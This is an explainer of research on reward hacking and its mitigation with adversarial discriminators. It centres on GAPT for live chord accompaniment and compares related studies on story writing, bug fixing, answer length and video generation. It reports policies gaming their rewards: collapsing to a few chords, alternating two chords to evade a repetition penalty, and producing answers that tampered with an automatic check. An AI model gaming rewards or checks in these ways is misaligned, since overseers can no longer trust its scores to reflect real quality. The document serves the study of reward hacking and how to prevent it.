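ARA uses a filter to separate exploits from good responses. This would be hard in music, where every chord in a dull accompaniment may be correct. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. It exploited its reward by repeating a few safe chords. Their remedy, GAPT, adds a GAIL-style discriminator to the existing reward and labels everything the policy plays as a negative example.

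### How the accompanist collapsed

The policy chooses a chord for every sixteenth note, based only on what both players have played so far. The researchers first trained it to imitate songs from three pop and folk collections totalling about 23,000 songs. Imitation alone worked poorly in live play because finished songs contain few mistakes for the policy to learn to recover from.

They then used reinforcement learning with a coherence reward for chords that fit the melody. This reward averages the scores of eight models. Four measure how close the melody and chords are in a learned representation, and four estimate the probability that the two belong together rather than being randomly paired.

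The chords then fitted better but varied less. One musician who played with a model trained this way complained that it "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The policy collapsed despite several familiar safeguards. Averaging eight models did not prevent this, probably because a safe chord really does fit the melody, so the models mostly agree. A KL penalty did not prevent it either. Another rule penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a policy can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords.

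### Adding the discriminator

GAPT repeats four steps:

1. The policy accompanies a batch of melodies.
2. Each performance earns the coherence reward, minus any penalties for breaking rules, plus −log(1 − D). The three parts have equal weight, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords came from a real song.
3. A reinforcement-learning step improves the policy.
4. At some steps, the discriminator trains on real songs' chords as positives and the policy's latest chords as negatives.

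The discriminator receives only the chords, so it learns which progressions are typical of real songs. The coherence reward measures how well the chords fit the melody.

To keep the discriminator from learning too fast for the policy, Wu and colleagues updated it once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average of −log(1 − D) over the last three policy updates exceeded 1. If every performance had the same D, that D would have to be above 0.63, compared with 0.5 when the policy matches the data.

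In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator changed 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times during the remaining 800. It is therefore frozen most of the time, but it updates when an exploit raises its average score past the threshold.

Other researchers have used similar triggers. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) retrained an image generator's reward model when generated images outscored the reference images on average. Damani and colleagues updated their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers fell below 80%.

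### Results with recorded, simulated and human partners

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of the melody's sounding time in which the note being played belongs to the current chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct chord patterns in a set of performances. The score is 1 if all the performances are identical and equals the number of performances if they have nothing in common.

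Each cell in the table gives harmony, then diversity. ReaLchords is an earlier method that uses the coherence reward without a discriminator.

| Training | Test songs | Songs from an unseen collection | Learned melody agent | Live musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368, 29.5 | 0.362, 16.4 | 0.650, 18.1 | 0.448, 12.5 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484, 21.0 | 0.475, 8.4 | 0.626, 7.5 | 0.462, 9.8 |
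| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476, 20.8 | 0.447, 8.0 | 0.540, 5.7 | not tested |
| GAPT | 0.497, 26.6 | 0.470, 11.3 | 0.648, 12.9 | 0.467, 11.8 |
| Original chords | 0.727, 27.9 | 0.784, 11.0 | – | – |

With fixed melodies, the discriminator brought diversity close to that of the original songs, both on the test songs and on an unseen collection of 502 songs. Over three training runs, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. Harmony rose from 0.477 to 0.497, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviation with the discriminator was 0.017. In a separate test, the researchers shifted the melody by six semitones partway through, and GAPT's harmony recovered quickly.

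GAPT also includes an entropy bonus for varied actions, which ReaLchords lacks. GAPT without the discriminator had almost the same diversity as ReaLchords, so the bonus seems to have had little effect on diversity. The discriminator had a similar effect with a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, raising diversity on the test songs from 16.9 to 26.6.

The learned melody agent improvises and adapts to the chords it receives. With this partner, the discriminator clearly improved both harmony and diversity, but a policy trained only by imitation matched GAPT on harmony and beat it on diversity. Wu and colleagues suggest that the melody agent adapted to the chord policy, which left the policy with fewer mistakes to recover from. Doing well with this agent is therefore weak evidence that a policy will do well with people.

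In the live test, 12 experienced musicians each played with the imitation-only model, ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. With each model they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while following the upcoming chords. Each task took one to two minutes. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how well the harmony matched their melody, how quickly the model adapted, and how much control they felt they had.

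GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control (p < 0.05), but the researchers report no significant lead for harmony. These ratings do not isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ReaLchords also trained on fewer songs and had no entropy bonus, and the musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator.

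### Why the penalty raised variety

The discriminator scores one performance at a time. A simple accompaniment can be perfectly realistic, but the discriminator gives it a low score when the policy plays it more often than it appears in real songs.

Suppose the data contain four kinds of progression, each 25% of the total, and a collapsed policy plays one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each. With the best possible discriminator, the added reward is 0.26 for the overused kind and 1.79 for each of the others. The policy earns more by playing the neglected kinds more often, until each kind makes up 25% of its performances and earns 0.69.

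The discriminator increased variety because it pushed the policy towards the data, and the exploiting policy's output was less varied than the data. If a policy is more varied than the data, the discriminator can reduce variety. On the unseen collection, the imitation-only policy had a diversity score of 16.4, compared with 11.0 for the original songs, so matching the songs would have made it less varied.

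The effect also depends on what the policy can produce. Ye and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which the teacher's outputs formed several clusters but the student could produce only one. Ordinary imitation spread the student's outputs across the teacher's whole range, while training against an updated discriminator concentrated them on the part the student could reach.

When Damani and colleagues trained a story-writing model only on a language-model judge's preferences, it learned a narrow exploit. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding a discriminator made the stories more varied and closer to the human ones. The stories written with the discriminator had a 22% win rate against human stories, only slightly below that of the model trained on preferences alone.

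### A good style that the data lack

If the policy finds a good style of accompaniment that appears in none of the songs, the added reward for it falls towards 0, compared with 0.69 for a style that the policy plays as often as real songs do. The policy can favour the new style only if its other rewards are at least 0.69 higher, and an exploit with the same advantage can persist too. The coherence models learned from the same kind of songs, so they may also underrate the new style. The evaluations did not test whether good new styles were lost, because the diversity score does not measure whether a progression is new.

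When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs and rewarded it only for passing tests, it tended to rewrite whole programs. This approach was missing from the data, in which human programmers had made small edits. With the discriminator, the model made small edits too, and its accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the tests alone. Most users would prefer the small edits, but the discriminator would also penalise a rewrite that made a badly written program clearer.

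Because the penalty is limited, it can also fail to stop an exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties but kept the discriminator, the policy produced malformed chord sequences that never occur in real songs. One likely reason is that −log(1 − D) cannot fall below zero, so a policy that uses an exploit loses only this part of the reward. Damani and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added the discriminator's score to the reward from an automatic check instead of multiplying the two. Answers that tampered with the check still earned a positive reward.

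Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered the accompanist's harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456 and left diversity almost unchanged, at 26.3. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered harmony to 0.467 and diversity to 23.5, perhaps because it could then memorise particular songs.

### Updated and frozen discriminators

Wu and colleagues did not test a discriminator that stayed frozen throughout policy training, but Ye and colleagues compared frozen and updated discriminators with language models. Updating the discriminator prevented the very long answers that a frozen one had encouraged, but it did not keep answers as short as the teacher's. On the main test, the largest model's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, compared with 329 for the teacher.

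Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer adults and children differently, using 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. Their discriminator took eight features of each answer as input: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. In the updated version, they refitted it throughout training, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent answers and their matching demonstrations.

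The table shows how often the trained model beat the original one, according to a language-model judge. The test used 800 comparisons per model and excluded ties.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fine-tuned on the demonstrations | all eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | all eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Already fine-tuned on the demonstrations | without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
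| Original | without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Updating the discriminator made the largest difference for the fine-tuned model when length was one of the features. The frozen discriminator scored longer answers higher, and the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the frozen discriminator scored the model's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time. With updates, the average length rose only from 553 tokens to 648. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the model trained with updates 84.2% of the time.

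When the researchers started from the original model, length did not grow uncontrollably even with a frozen discriminator, and the direct comparison was inconclusive (53.4%, 95% confidence interval 48.9% to 57.8%). Updating the discriminator made almost no difference once they removed length from the features. If designers already know which feature a policy will exploit, removing it may work about as well as updating the discriminator. The confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs, and all the win rates depend on one judge.

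Updating the reward model can also help when it is not a discriminator. In *Cooper* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 with a frozen reward model, but ended at 58.05% with an updated one.

A discriminator trained only on the latest answers can overreact to temporary changes in the policy. Ma and colleagues give an example with two answer types, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, while the student gives it 20% of the time. The best discriminator then scores A 2.77 points above B. If half of its negatives are older answers, split evenly between A and B, the gap shrinks to 2.01. The student still gains by moving towards A, but the reward changes less from one update to the next.

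Updating the learned reward may not be enough on its own. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a video model against a frozen reward. The learned reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28 and the videos became more alike. When the researchers updated the reward without other safeguards, the motion score was 84 at step 350 but fell to 17 by step 450. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse.

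Their full method stops increasing a video's score once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, and keeps the internal features of the two videos similar. It also trains the reward model to rank good real videos above poor ones, so that the score reflects quality as well as realism. With these additions, the motion score was 87 at step 600. Image quality was 64, down from 68 before training.
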